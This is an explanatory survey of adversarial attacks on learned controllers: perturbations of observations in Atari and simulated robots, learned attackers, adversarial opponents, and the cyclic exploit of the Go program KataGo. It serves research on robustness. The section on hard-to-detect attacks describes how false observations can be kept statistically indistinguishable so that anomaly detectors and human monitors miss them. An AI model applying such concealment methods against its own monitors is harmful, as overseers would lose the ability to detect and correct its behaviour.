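# Robustness of learning-based control to adversarial attacks: guarantees and limits

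## What a learned controller is and how it can be attacked

A learned controller is a program, usually a neural network, that learns from data or from trial and error how to steer a machine or play a game. It repeatedly takes in an observation and puts out an action until the task ends. Researchers have built learned controllers for video games, robots, cars and power grids. Small deliberate changes to the observations, or an opponent that plays in an unfamiliar way, can make these controllers fail. A controller is robust to an attack if it still performs its task during the attack.

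This subject combines two older fields, robust control and adversarial machine learning. Engineers who design feedback systems developed robust control from the late 1970s. Because no model of a machine is exact, they define a bounded set of possible errors and disturbances and look for one controller that works for all of them. Adversarial machine learning started with spam filters in the early 2000s and grew quickly after 2014, when researchers showed that tiny changes to an image could make a deep neural network misclassify it. By 2017 researchers were running the same attacks on networks that play Atari video games. An obvious defence was to train the network against a simulated attacker. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, point out that such training follows the worst-case approach of robust control.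 It looks for the controller π with the lowest cost J under the most damaging disturbance δ, that is, the minimum over π of the maximum over δ of J(π, δ). Robust control comes with proofs, but they mostly apply to linear systems, and the method sacrifices some performance, according to Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*. The proofs usually don't cover a neural network that steers a nonlinear robot.

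### The control loop

Engineers call the system they control the plant, whether it is a chemical works, a walking robot or a computer game. At time t the plant is in a state s(t), which for a robot might be the positions and speeds of all its joints. The controller receives an observation of this state, often noisy or incomplete, and maps it to an action a(t). The plant then moves to a new state according to its dynamics, which give the probability of each next state based on the current state and the action. The controller receives an observation of the new state, and the cycle repeats. The plant and controller together form the closed loop, and the mapping from observations to actions is also called the policy, written π.

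The designer scores each step with a number called the reward. The return is the total reward over one episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish. During training, designers usually give later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward that arrives t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. Machine-learning researchers maximise a reward, whereas control engineers tend to minimise a cost, which is the same quantity with the opposite sign.

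In reinforcement learning, an algorithm tries out actions on the plant or a simulation of it and adjusts the weights of the controller's network to raise the expected return. In imitation learning, the designer trains the controller to reproduce an expert's recorded actions. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes this approach as a dominant technique across many kinds of sequential decision-making. The simplest form of imitation learning, behaviour cloning, fits the expert's actions by ordinary supervised learning, without practice on the plant.

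Engineers can also fit a model of the plant to data and use the model to compute actions. Brunke and colleagues write the dynamics as the sum of a known part, based on prior knowledge such as physics, and an unknown part learned from data. If the engineer can bound the unknown part, control theory may still provide a guarantee for the whole loop. Model-free reinforcement learning builds no such model, which makes it easy to apply to new plants but leaves much less to base a proof on.

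### Perturbations and budgets

An adversarial perturbation is a change that an attacker computes to cause a failure. The problem would be trivial if the attacker could replace the observation with anything, so researchers set a perturbation budget, the largest change they allow. They measure the size of a perturbation with a norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value among its entries, and the ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

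The same perturbation can have very different sizes under different norms. If an attacker changes each of 10,000 pixels by 1/255 of the brightness range, the ℓ∞ norm is 1/255, about 0.004, while the ℓ2 norm is a hundred times larger, about 0.39. Budgets under the same norm can also be hard to compare. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255 for Atari games and 0.075 on rescaled joint readings for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The second budget is about nineteen times as large, but this doesn't mean the attack is nineteen times as strong, because the two figures have no common physical meaning.

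Budgets also differ in the time they cover. A per-step budget ε applies afresh at every step. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, instead give the attacker one ℓ2 budget B for the whole episode:

√(‖δ(0)‖² + ‖δ(1)‖² + ‖δ(2)‖² + …) ≤ B

The attacker may use all of B at one decisive moment or spread it over many steps. Spreading it evenly over 1,000 steps allows a perturbation of only about B/32 at each step.

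A white-box attacker knows the controller's weights, so it can compute the gradient of some measure of harm with respect to the observation and shift the observation in that direction. The simplest method takes a single step. Stronger methods take many small steps and, after each one, bring the perturbation back within its allowed size. A black-box attacker does not know the weights but can, for example, compute a perturbation on a substitute network and try it on the real one.

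### Where an attacker can act

An image classifier has one input at the time of use. A control loop offers more places to interfere:

| Point of attack | What the attacker changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | the reading that reaches the controller | a false GPS position |
| Action | the command on its way to the plant | the wheels turn further than the controller's command |
| Dynamics | how the plant responds | nearby cars change speed during a lane change |
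| Opponent | the behaviour of another player | a rival that exploits one particular Go program |
| Training data | demonstrations, rewards or the simulated environment | a hidden trigger that later sets off a chosen action |

Schott and colleagues mainly distinguish attacks on observations from attacks on dynamics. A false observation leaves the true state unchanged, so it can affect the future only if it changes the controller's action. A change to the dynamics directly alters the next state and everything after it, even if the controller acts as before. They also count attacks on actions as changes to the dynamics, because from the controller's side the same command now has a different effect.

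Attacks on actions and attacks by opponents can be sophisticated. *UNIDOOR* (2025), which is about planting hidden triggers during training, reviews one attack that picks each false action for its immediate harm and another that plans several steps ahead. It also describes how Wang and colleagues trained an opponent to beat superhuman Go programs using only its moves on the board. According to the survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), most attacks work through what it calls the state space, a broad category that includes observations, the environment and training data, and relatively few target rewards or actions.

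Control engineers had their own threat models before deep reinforcement learning took off. In *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries*, Teixeira, Shames and colleagues (2012) describe an attacker by how much of the system he knows, which data he can read and which he can alter. A replay attack, which records sensor data and plays them back later, needs no model of the plant, whereas a covert attack needs a full one. They class Stuxnet, the malware that reportedly disrupted an industrial control system, as an attack with considerable resources of every kind. Their attacker wants to drive the plant into an unsafe state without setting off an alarm, and their loop includes a detector that compares the readings with a model's predictions. Zhang and colleagues include no detector, and only the budget limits their attacker. The budget therefore stands in for whatever would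 keep a real attack small, and it may be a poor substitute if the real system checks its sensors against each other or does not check them at all.

The observation attack has received the most formal treatment. In Zhang and colleagues' version, the attacker replaces the true state s with a false one, ν(s), taken from an allowed set B(s). The controller acts on the false state while the plant moves on from the true one:

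a ~ π(· | ν(s)), then s′ ~ p(· | s, a)

Here "~" means "drawn at random from", p is the dynamics and s′ is the next state. With an ℓ∞ budget, B(s) contains every state whose entries each lie within ε of the corresponding entry of s. Their illustration is a car that drives into a wall because it planned its route from a slightly wrong GPS reading. The error doesn't change the car's true position. They assume the attacker responds to a given state the same way every time. Kumar and colleagues allow an attacker who remembers the episode so far and adapts, which is a stronger and probably more realistic assumption.

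### One wrong action and one wrong label

A controller's wrong action changes the state it must act on next, whereas a classifier's mistake on one photograph has no effect on the next photograph. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that perturbations in reinforcement learning compound along trajectories. How badly they compound depends on the feedback, and a plant whose state is a single number is enough to show this.

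Let the plant be

x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + u(t)

where the target is x = 0 and u is the action. Left alone, any error grows by 10% a step. The controller pushes back in proportion to its reading, and the attacker adds a false offset δ of size at most ε to that reading, so that u = −k(x + δ). The number k is the gain. Substitution gives

x(t+1) = (1.1 − k)x(t) − kδ(t)

Each false reading thus gives the state a push of at most kε. One step later the loop has multiplied what is left of that push by 1.1 − k, and it does so again at every step after. If the attacker chooses the signs so that all the pushes add up, the state approaches

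kε(1 + |1.1 − k| + |1.1 − k|² + …) = kε/(1 − |1.1 − k|)

The sum is finite only when k lies between 0.1 and 2.1. Three gains inside that range behave as follows:

| Gain k | State one step later, no attack | Largest change to one action | Worst lasting error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.9x | 0.2ε | 2ε |
| 1.1 | 0 | 1.1ε | 1.1ε |
| 2 | −0.9x | 2ε | 20ε |

Without an attacker, the gains 0.2 and 2 both reduce the error by 10% at each step, so a test in clean conditions that measured only the size of the error would show no difference between them. Under attack, the gain of 2 leads to an error ten times as large as the gain of 0.2. The gain of 0.2 is the least sensitive of the three to false readings, but it ends up with a larger error than the gain of 1.1 because it corrects too weakly and the effects of earlier false readings persist. No fixed gain guarantees an error below 1.1ε. Lowering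 the gain below k = 1.1 reduces the immediate effect of each false reading, but the lingering effects of earlier ones outweigh this benefit. Above k = 1.1, the controller overcorrects.

The error also depends on the type of attack. At k = 2, the attacker can cause an error of 20ε only by flipping the sign of the offset at every step, in time with the controller's overcorrections. A constant offset of the same size causes a lasting error of about 1.05ε, and offsets with random signs cause a typical error of about 4.6ε. An engineer who tested only for sensor bias and random noise would greatly underestimate the error an attacker could cause.

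For linear systems of any size, *System Level Synthesis* (2019) shows how to find the controller that minimises this worst-case magnification by solving a linear program, a standard and tractable type of optimisation. Neural networks have no equivalent method, and the magnification can occur without an attacker. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) studied controllers that imitate an expert without further practice on the plant. They proved that there are plants on which every smooth, deterministic imitator makes errors in use that exceed its training errors by a factor exponential in the number of steps. These plants are stable, meaning that disturbances die out quickly both when the plant is left alone and under the expert's control. The recordings are consistent with two possible plants, and feedback that suits one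 destabilises the other. In their simulation of such a plant, applying no control eventually gave smaller errors than any of the learned controllers. Controllers that commit to several actions at a time can avoid this problem, as can those trained on sufficiently varied demonstrations.

### Four kinds of claim

A robustness claim can be that the action stays the same, that the return stays high, that the state stays safe, or that the system stays stable. These four kinds of claim are easy to confuse.

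*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) defines the claim about actions as the largest perturbation size below which the controller picks the same action in a given state as it would without the attack. This definition suits controllers that choose from a few discrete actions, such as the buttons in a game. When actions are continuous, almost any perturbation changes them slightly, so the claim instead bounds the size of the change. If the action stays the same at every step, the whole episode runs as it would have without the attack, but the controller may still perform badly. With k = 0, the controller in the example ignores its readings, so no attack on them can change its action, yet the state diverges even without an attack.

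Wu and colleagues seek a lower bound on the return that holds under any attack within the budget, even if the attack changes some actions. In Kumar and colleagues' example of Pong, the paddle's movements matter a great deal as the ball approaches and hardly at all while it moves away. A method that certifies each action separately loses its guarantee for the whole episode if it fails to certify a single step, even one where the action hardly matters. Zhang and colleagues report a Pong controller that kept the maximum score of 21 under a strong attack. Their method could not certify any of the controller's actions, so a different attack might still lower the score.

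Safety depends on the states themselves, such as whether a car stays in its lane or a tank overflows. A high return does not ensure safety. In the earlier example with a gain of 2, suppose the state is safe while |x| is at most 10ε, and each safe step of a 1,000-step episode earns one point. If the state starts at the target, seven well-timed false readings push it to about 10.4ε, and it is back inside the limit one step after the attack stops. The return drops only from 1,000 to 999, even though the one unsafe step could be a car hitting a wall.

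The same loop is stable throughout. Brunke and colleagues generally use "stability" to mean that the state remains bounded or, in a stronger form, that it converges to the target. The state cannot be expected to converge under a lasting attack, so the useful definition requires the error to stay within a bound that depends on the size of the attack, and to die away when the attack ends. Here that bound is 20ε, twice the distance to the wall. Safety does not imply stability either, since a car can weave from side to side forever without leaving its lane.

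Claims of the same kind can differ in strength. Brunke and colleagues distinguish safety constraints that hold at every step for every allowed disturbance, constraints that hold with at least a stated probability, and constraints that training only encourages, for instance by penalizing violations. The first two can support a certificate, which is a proof that, with certainty or with the stated probability, no attack within the budget causes the named failure. The third supports no such proof, however well the controller does in tests.

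## Experiments in simulation: false observations

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) carried out the first such attacks on trained controllers in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*. They attacked controllers for the Atari games Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders, which they had trained with three algorithms. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the return that each action will lead to, called its Q-value, and picks the action with the highest estimate. The other two algorithms, TRPO and A3C, train a network that gives each action a probability. The controllers observed the last four frames, each reduced to 84 × 84 grey pixels with a brightness between 0 and 1.

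They borrowed the fast gradient sign method from work on image classifiers. It computes the perturbation η in one step:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the observation, θ the network's weights and y its output. The loss J is low when the network strongly favours the action it ranks first. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives the effect of each pixel on this loss, and the attacker changes every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. The method assumes that the controller's first choice is good, so that pushing the controller towards any other action does harm.

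Tiny changes to individual pixels can have a large combined effect because four frames contain 28,224 pixels. Suppose the loss is linear near x and every pixel has a slope of the same size w. With ε = 0.001, the attacker's changes all add up and raise the loss by about 28w. If the signs were random, most of the changes would cancel and the typical effect would be about 0.17w, which is 168 times smaller. The slopes in a real network differ in size, which narrows the gap but usually leaves it large.

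In many cases, a perturbation of ε = 0.001 cut the return by half or more. Huang and colleagues averaged only ten episodes per result and tested at most three controllers for each game and algorithm, but the drops were large and appeared in every game. The DQN controllers tended to be the most vulnerable. An attacker who concentrated the same total change on a few pixels did even more damage. In Pong, this attacker's best perturbation was a fake ball below the real one.

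Huang and colleagues also tested an attack that did not use the target controller's weights. They trained a second controller for the same game, computed perturbations on it and applied them to the target's observations. This attack was weaker than one computed with the target's own weights, even when the two controllers differed only in their random starting weights. It was weaker still when they were trained with different algorithms, but in most games it still lowered the score considerably. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes similar transfer among DQN, A2C and PPO controllers, although perturbations computed on A2C had to be applied more often. Keeping the weights secret therefore offers limited protection if the attacker can train a controller for the same task.

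### Choosing the moment

Huang and colleagues perturbed every frame, including the many in which the controller's action hardly matters. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, tried perturbing fewer frames in Pong. Perturbing every tenth frame did little harm. They then attacked only when the controller's value function, its estimate of future return, was above a threshold, a sign that the controller was about to score. This did much more harm with about 120 perturbed frames per episode, compared with 125 for the fixed schedule. They also found that computing a new perturbation every tenth frame and reusing it on the frames in between did as much harm as computing a new one for every frame.

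Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, timed their attack by the gap between the probabilities of the most and least preferred actions:

c(s) = maxₐ π(a | s) − minₐ π(a | s)

The attacker acted only when c(s), which measures how strongly the controller prefers an action, reached a threshold. It then pushed the controller towards its least preferred action. Across five Atari games, attacking about 25% of the steps did as much damage as attacking all of them. Under a fixed ℓ2 budget for the whole episode, an attacker who perturbs a quarter of the steps can make each perturbation twice as large as if it perturbed every step. The rule is a heuristic because c(s) does not measure how much reward is at stake.

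Lin and colleagues also tried to steer the controller into a chosen state. They trained a model to predict future frames, sampled 2,000 sequences of actions, kept the 400 that ended closest to the target, and repeated the search around those. The attacker then perturbed the observation so that the controller would take the first action of the best sequence, and planned again from the resulting state. For targets less than 40 steps away, the attack worked more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. It worked less well in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the frame predictions were poorer. The targets were states that random play had reached, so the experiment doesn't measure how easily an attacker could bring about a particular disaster.

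### Choosing the false reading

A robot controller outputs continuous quantities such as joint torques, so there is no single preferred action to push it away from. In their 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues proposed two attacks for this case. The maximal action difference attack picks the allowed false state ŝ that changes the action most, by maximising

(μ(s) − μ(ŝ))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(s) − μ(ŝ))

where μ(s) is the controller's average action in state s and Σ describes the random variation it adds to its actions. A change therefore counts for more if it is large compared with that variation. But the largest change of action need not be the most harmful one.

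Their robust Sarsa attack estimates the harm directly. The attacker watches the controller run and fits a function Q(s, a) that predicts the return after action a in state s. It fits Q by moving Q(s, a) towards r + γQ(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state and action. A penalty keeps Q from changing sharply when the action changes slightly, because such jumps are often estimation errors that would mislead the attacker. The attacker then looks for the false state ŝ with the lowest Q(s, μ(ŝ)), the predicted return when the controller is in state s but acts on ŝ.

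Zhang and colleagues tested these attacks on three simulated robots: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d and a humanoid. They trained the controllers with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and without any defence. The critic attack in the table is an older method based on the value estimates that PPO learns during training. Each score is an average over 50 episodes:

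| Attack | Hopper (ε = 0.075) | Walker2d (ε = 0.05) | Humanoid (ε = 0.075) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,168 | 4,620 | 5,271 |
| Random noise | 2,915 | 4,480 | 5,648 |
| Critic | 1,799 | 4,589 | 5,495 |
| Maximal action difference | 1,505 | 4,469 | 1,140 |
| Robust Sarsa | 779 | 914 | 1,036 |
| Both new attacks combined | 733 | 927 | 884 |

The Walker2d controller kept at least 96% of its score under random noise, the critic attack and the maximal action difference attack, but robust Sarsa reduced its score by 80% with the same budget. A tester who had used only the first three would have called the controller robust.

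Undefended DQN controllers for Atari did no better. An attack with ε = 1/255 and ten gradient steps per frame reduced the Pong score from 21, the maximum, to −21, the minimum. It reduced the Freeway score from 34 to 0 and the BankHeist score from 1,308 to 56.

### Why random noise is a weak test

Random noise reduced Hopper's score by 8%, while the strongest attack within the same limits reduced it by 77%. The noise test estimates average performance when errors have no relation to the task. An attacker chooses the most harmful combination of errors at every step, in response to what the robot is doing. The one-dimensional loop described earlier showed the same contrast at a gain of 2.

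Running more random episodes does little to fix this. If a tester moves each of Hopper's 11 readings up or down by ε at random, the chance of hitting one particular combination of signs is 1 in 2,048. The chance of hitting the right combination twice in a row is about 1 in 4 million, and a damaging attack may last for hundreds of steps. An attacker doesn't need the exact worst combination, so these odds overstate the difficulty somewhat, but they show why chance rarely produces a sustained attack. A good score under random noise is evidence that the controller can cope with ordinary sensor noise of that size and kind, but it is very little evidence that the controller can withstand an attacker.

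### Learning the attack

Robust Sarsa estimates future harm on the assumption that the controller will go on acting as it did while the attacker was watching. It does not plan a series of false readings that build on one another. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, treated the attacker's task as a control problem of its own. If the controller is fixed, the attacker can regard it as part of the plant. The attacker's action is then the false state ŝ, its reward is the controller's reward with the sign reversed, and the plant moves according to

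p̂(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σₐ π(a | ŝ) p(s′ | s, a)

This is an ordinary decision problem whose best solution is the strongest possible attack within the given budget. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can search for that attack. The attacker does not need the controller's gradients or the plant's equations, but must be able to run the controller and plant together many times and see the rewards.

The same paper includes a small grid world with no neural network. The controller stores the best action for every square in a table and reaches its goal without difficulty. An attacker who can shift the controller's apparent position by one square makes it walk into a trap again and again. Part of the weakness therefore lies in the task and the chosen policy, and a smoother network would not remove that part.

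Searching for the best false state is hard when the observation is an image, because the attacker has to choose thousands of pixel values at every step. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, divide the search between a learned "director", which decides how the controller's action should change, and an "actor", which uses the controller's gradients to find a perturbation that has this effect. In an Atari game the director chooses among at most 18 actions, which makes its learning problem far smaller. However, the attacker must know the controller's weights.

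Sun and colleagues compared the attacks on undefended PPO controllers for four simulated robots, including the two-legged runner HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant:

| Attack | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,167 | 4,472 | 7,117 | 5,687 |
| Random noise | 2,101 | 3,007 | 5,486 | 5,261 |
| Robust Sarsa | 794 | 1,336 | 489 | 268 |
| Learned attacker (2021) | 636 | 1,086 | −660 | −872 |
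| Director and actor | 160 | 804 | −356 | −2,580 |

Robust Sarsa almost stopped the Ant, while the learned attacker made it run the wrong way, which is why the scores are negative. Random noise reduced Hopper's score to 2,101 here, compared with 2,915 in the 2020 tests, although the clean score and the budget were the same. Such figures evidently depend on details of the set-up, so small differences between papers probably mean little.

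In Atari games, the gap between the two learned attacks was much wider. With a budget of only 0.0002, the director and actor lowered a DQN controller's Pong score from 21 to −21. The 2021 method, given the same number of training steps, left the score at 20.

Sun and colleagues prove that the best possible director would yield the strongest attack, but training may not find that director. On HalfCheetah, for example, the older attack still did more damage. A controller's score under a learned attack is therefore only an upper limit on its worst-case score.

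### Attacks that are hard to detect

A budget limits the size of each false reading but not how odd the sequence looks. A robot whose reported position jumps back and forth in ways that its motors could not produce would alert any competent monitor. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, added a limit on detectability:

KL(ρ₀ ‖ ρ₁) ≤ D

Here ρ₀ is the probability distribution of whole sequences of observations and actions without an attack, and ρ₁ is the distribution under attack. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero only if they are identical. If D = 0, no test based on the controller's own observations and actions can do better than guessing.

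Franzmeyer and colleagues illustrate this with a one-step task that begins in one of two states, with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. An attacker who always reports the wrong state lowers the expected return from 1 to 0, but then the rarer state is reported two-thirds of the time, which a monitor would notice over many episodes. The attacker can instead lie every time in the rare state and half the time in the common one. The rare state is then reported with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, which matches its true frequency. With their choice of rewards, the expected return is 1/6, so in this case complete concealment weakens the attack only slightly.

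In experiments on simulated robots, the attacker made false observations undetectable by choosing a false initial state and computing what would follow from it, given the controller's actions and the true dynamics. The resulting observations were physically consistent but did not match the actual episode. The attacker needed a good model of the plant, as in the covert attack that control engineers had described ten years earlier.

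Franzmeyer and colleagues also trained attackers with D above zero and tested them against an anomaly detector with a false alarm rate of 3%. The detector caught older attacks almost every time but rarely caught the new ones. The older attacks did more harm when nobody was monitoring, but the new ones did more harm on average when every detected attack was counted as harmless. The researchers had tuned D to this detector's sensitivity on each task, so a better detector might catch more of the new attacks. In a small study, ten people watched videos of two simple tasks and readily spotted the older attacks, but they flagged the new ones about as often as normal runs. The sample is too small to rule out a modest difference. The theoretical argument does not cover monitors with a second sensor that the attacker cannot alter.

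### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later attacks have needed less information and targeted more specific kinds of harm. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) reviews attacks that link perturbations across time steps, and others that succeed against controllers trained to resist attack. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026), Fan, Jiang and colleagues attacked controllers trained to earn reward while obeying safety limits. Their attacker has recordings of 20 safe episodes and its own simulator of the task, but it cannot access the controller's weights or test inputs on the controller.

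The attack uses the safe recordings to learn a score for how far an observation departs from them, a substitute controller, and a model of the plant. At each step it searches for a perturbation that would make the substitute choose an action that, according to the plant model, leads to an observation with a high score. It then feeds this perturbation to the real controller. On CarRun, a simulated driving task with at most 300 steps, the average number of steps that broke a safety limit rose from 0.1 to 257. On a second driving task, MetaDrive, it rose from 0.01 to 12, while the return only dropped from 256.5 to 246.7. The attack worked almost as well when the recordings came from a different controller for the same task.

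Fan and colleagues' attack did more harm than random perturbations in 12 of 15 combinations of task and budget and less in the other three, a less one-sided result than in the earlier comparisons. In DroneRun, a simulated flying task, uniform noise with a budget of 0.10 caused about 129 violations per episode, against 66 for the attack. Random noise takes little compute and is worth including in a test, provided that the test also includes other perturbations.

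Researchers have also studied vision-language-action models, large models that convert camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) reports simulated attacks with image patches computed from only the first part of an episode. These models can be fragile even without an attacker. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) tested seven of them under disturbances not optimised to cause failure, such as delayed actions and distracting objects. Success rates fell from 95% to 50% for AVA-VLA and from 94% to 58% for CogACT, so AVA-VLA was clearly worse under disturbance despite its slightly better score without it.

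Results are still hard to compare across papers. Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) say in *RoAd-RL* that most researchers still write their own attacks and choose their own budgets and metrics. They offer a common software library, which they used to test 192 combinations of attack and defence. The library's three built-in attacks all use the controller's gradients at the current step, and none learns to plan ahead. Given what learned attackers did to the Ant and to Pong, good scores against these three would be weak evidence of robustness.

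### From the simulator to a real attack

A successful attack in simulation proves that the controller fails on those inputs in that simulator, and anyone with the same software can repeat it. An unsuccessful attack proves much less. A stronger attack may still succeed, as happened with Walker2d and Pong, and only a certificate can rule that out.

An attacker often could not deliver the false observations that use the smallest budgets. Ordinary digital images store brightness in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004, and rounding removes any change smaller than half a step. Huang and colleagues point out that their perturbations with ε = 0.001 vanish when the image is converted to this format. The budget of 0.0002 that ruined the Pong controller is about a twentieth of a step. To use such perturbations, an attacker would have to change the numbers inside the computer after it had processed the image,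 and someone with that access might find it easier to change the controller's commands. The attacks with ε = 1/255 would survive rounding, but the attacker would still have to alter the whole frame before each decision.

Similarly, the attacks on robots usually require the attacker to know the true state at every step and to be able to change every reading at once, whereas a real intruder may control only one sensor. Fan and colleagues' attack requires less knowledge of the controller but the same access to its inputs. Even in their short test on a real mobile robot, they altered the processed observation inside the software rather than trying to deceive the camera.

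## Experiments in simulation: hostile opponents

An opponent can make a controller fail without direct access to its inputs, because a controller that shares its environment with other players has to observe them, and the opponent can change those observations by moving. For example, a pedestrian cannot add noise to a car's camera images but can choose where to stand. Researchers call an opponent trained to exploit a particular controller an adversarial policy, and the controller the victim.

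In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) demonstrated the attack on simulated humanoid robots. Another team had trained the victims for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps by self-play, in which a controller practises against copies or earlier versions of the players in its own training run. Gleave and colleagues froze each victim's weights and trained a new opponent against it.

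The frozen victim was part of the opponent's environment, as in Zhang and colleagues' later work on false observations, but here the opponent controlled only its own body. It had no access to the victim's weights, and its only reward came at the end of the game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. It trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's training.

In the game You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. A normal blocker won 47% of episodes, and an adversarial blocker won 86% even though it never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched.

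To find out why, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's observation of the blocker's position with a fixed, typical value. The runner then beat the adversarial blocker 99% of the time, but the same change raised a normal blocker's wins from 47% to 78%. The attack therefore worked through what the runner observed. Unfamiliar behaviour alone did not explain it, since blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of episodes. In a penalty shootout, however, such opponents won 30% to 50%, so unfamiliar behaviour may account for part of the attacker's success there.

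The attack was less reliable in sumo wrestling, where a robot loses if it falls. The attacker learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of episodes while trying to tackle it, but the attacker won only 62% and 45% of episodes against two others, less often than ordinary opponents did. It did even worse when the wrestlers had four-legged bodies. Gleave and colleagues suggest that victims are easier to attack when the opponent controls more of what they observe (24 numbers for the humanoid, 15 for the four-legged robot). The two bodies also differ in other ways, such as how easily they fall, so the comparison is weak evidence for this explanation.

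Training the runner further against the adversarial blocker cut the blocker's wins to about 10%. When Gleave and colleagues repeated the attack on the retrained runner, a new blocker won at least as often as the first had originally, this time by tripping the runner.

### The attack on KataGo

The humanoid robots were less capable than people, so their weakness might have come from a lack of skill. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 × 19. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it, and the player who controls more of the board wins.

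KataGo's neural network gives a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. A tree search then examines possible continuations one position at a time. At KataGo's own turns within the search, it follows the move c with the highest value of

V(c) + α p(c) √(N − 1) / (1 + N(c))

V(c) is the average win estimate among the positions examined after c, p(c) is the network's probability for c, N(c) is the number of positions examined after c, N is the size of the whole branch, and α is a constant. The search mostly follows moves that the network rates highly, but it also gives some weight to moves it has hardly examined. Go programmers measure search in visits, roughly the number of positions examined per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman beyond 128 visits.

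Their attacker had a network and search similar to the victim's, but its search used the victim's own network to choose the victim's moves. It could query that network but not read its weights. The attacker started from random weights and trained against early versions of KataGo. As its win rate rose, it moved on to stronger versions, and then to KataGo with more search.

The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search by inducing it to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead. A hand-written rule against early passing stopped this completely. Wang and colleagues then trained a second attacker against the patched program, and it found a different weakness. With 600 visits of its own, this attacker had the following results against the unpatched KataGo:

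| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last two figures are rough. Winning 36 of 50 games is compatible with a true win rate between about 58% and 84%. Still, 10 million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, so this much search isn't a practical defence.

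### The cyclic weakness

The second attacker places a small group of stones and lures KataGo into surrounding it with a ring. The attacker then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, KataGo could have saved the ring as late as move 189 with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find.

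The large cycle seems to cause the error. KataGo's developer, David Wu, argued in a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* that the program solves similar problems when there is no large cycle. In many misjudged positions, breaking the cycle corrects the evaluation even if the other tactical features stay the same. Wang and colleagues changed the colour of one stone in a position, which barely affected the true state of the game but greatly changed KataGo's evaluation.

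More search helps if it reaches far enough ahead. In ten positions where KataGo had made a losing move with 1,600 visits, it found a winning move in eight when given 500,000. But by the end of its training, the attacker had learned to set deeper traps. In the games it won against KataGo with 10 million visits, KataGo's last chance to save the game came on average 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 moves in an earlier attacker's wins against KataGo with 1,600 visits. In five positions from games where KataGo used 1 million visits, it did not find a saving move even with a billion.

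People can carry out the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacking program's games and then won 14 of 15 games against a strong KataGo-based program on a public server, without computer help. Pelrine also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, a very large advantage. Other players have used the attack against the programs Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt. Without further training, the attacking program won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

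Yet the attacker is a poor Go player. A novice on the team beat it, and it reached only a beginner's rank in more than 2,300 public games. The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the attacker, so Go players cannot all be ranked on a single scale where the stronger player usually wins.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, Wu set 0.08% of KataGo's training games to start from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker could no longer beat KataGo when KataGo used even a little search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the updated networks, and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, again by capturing a ring of stones.

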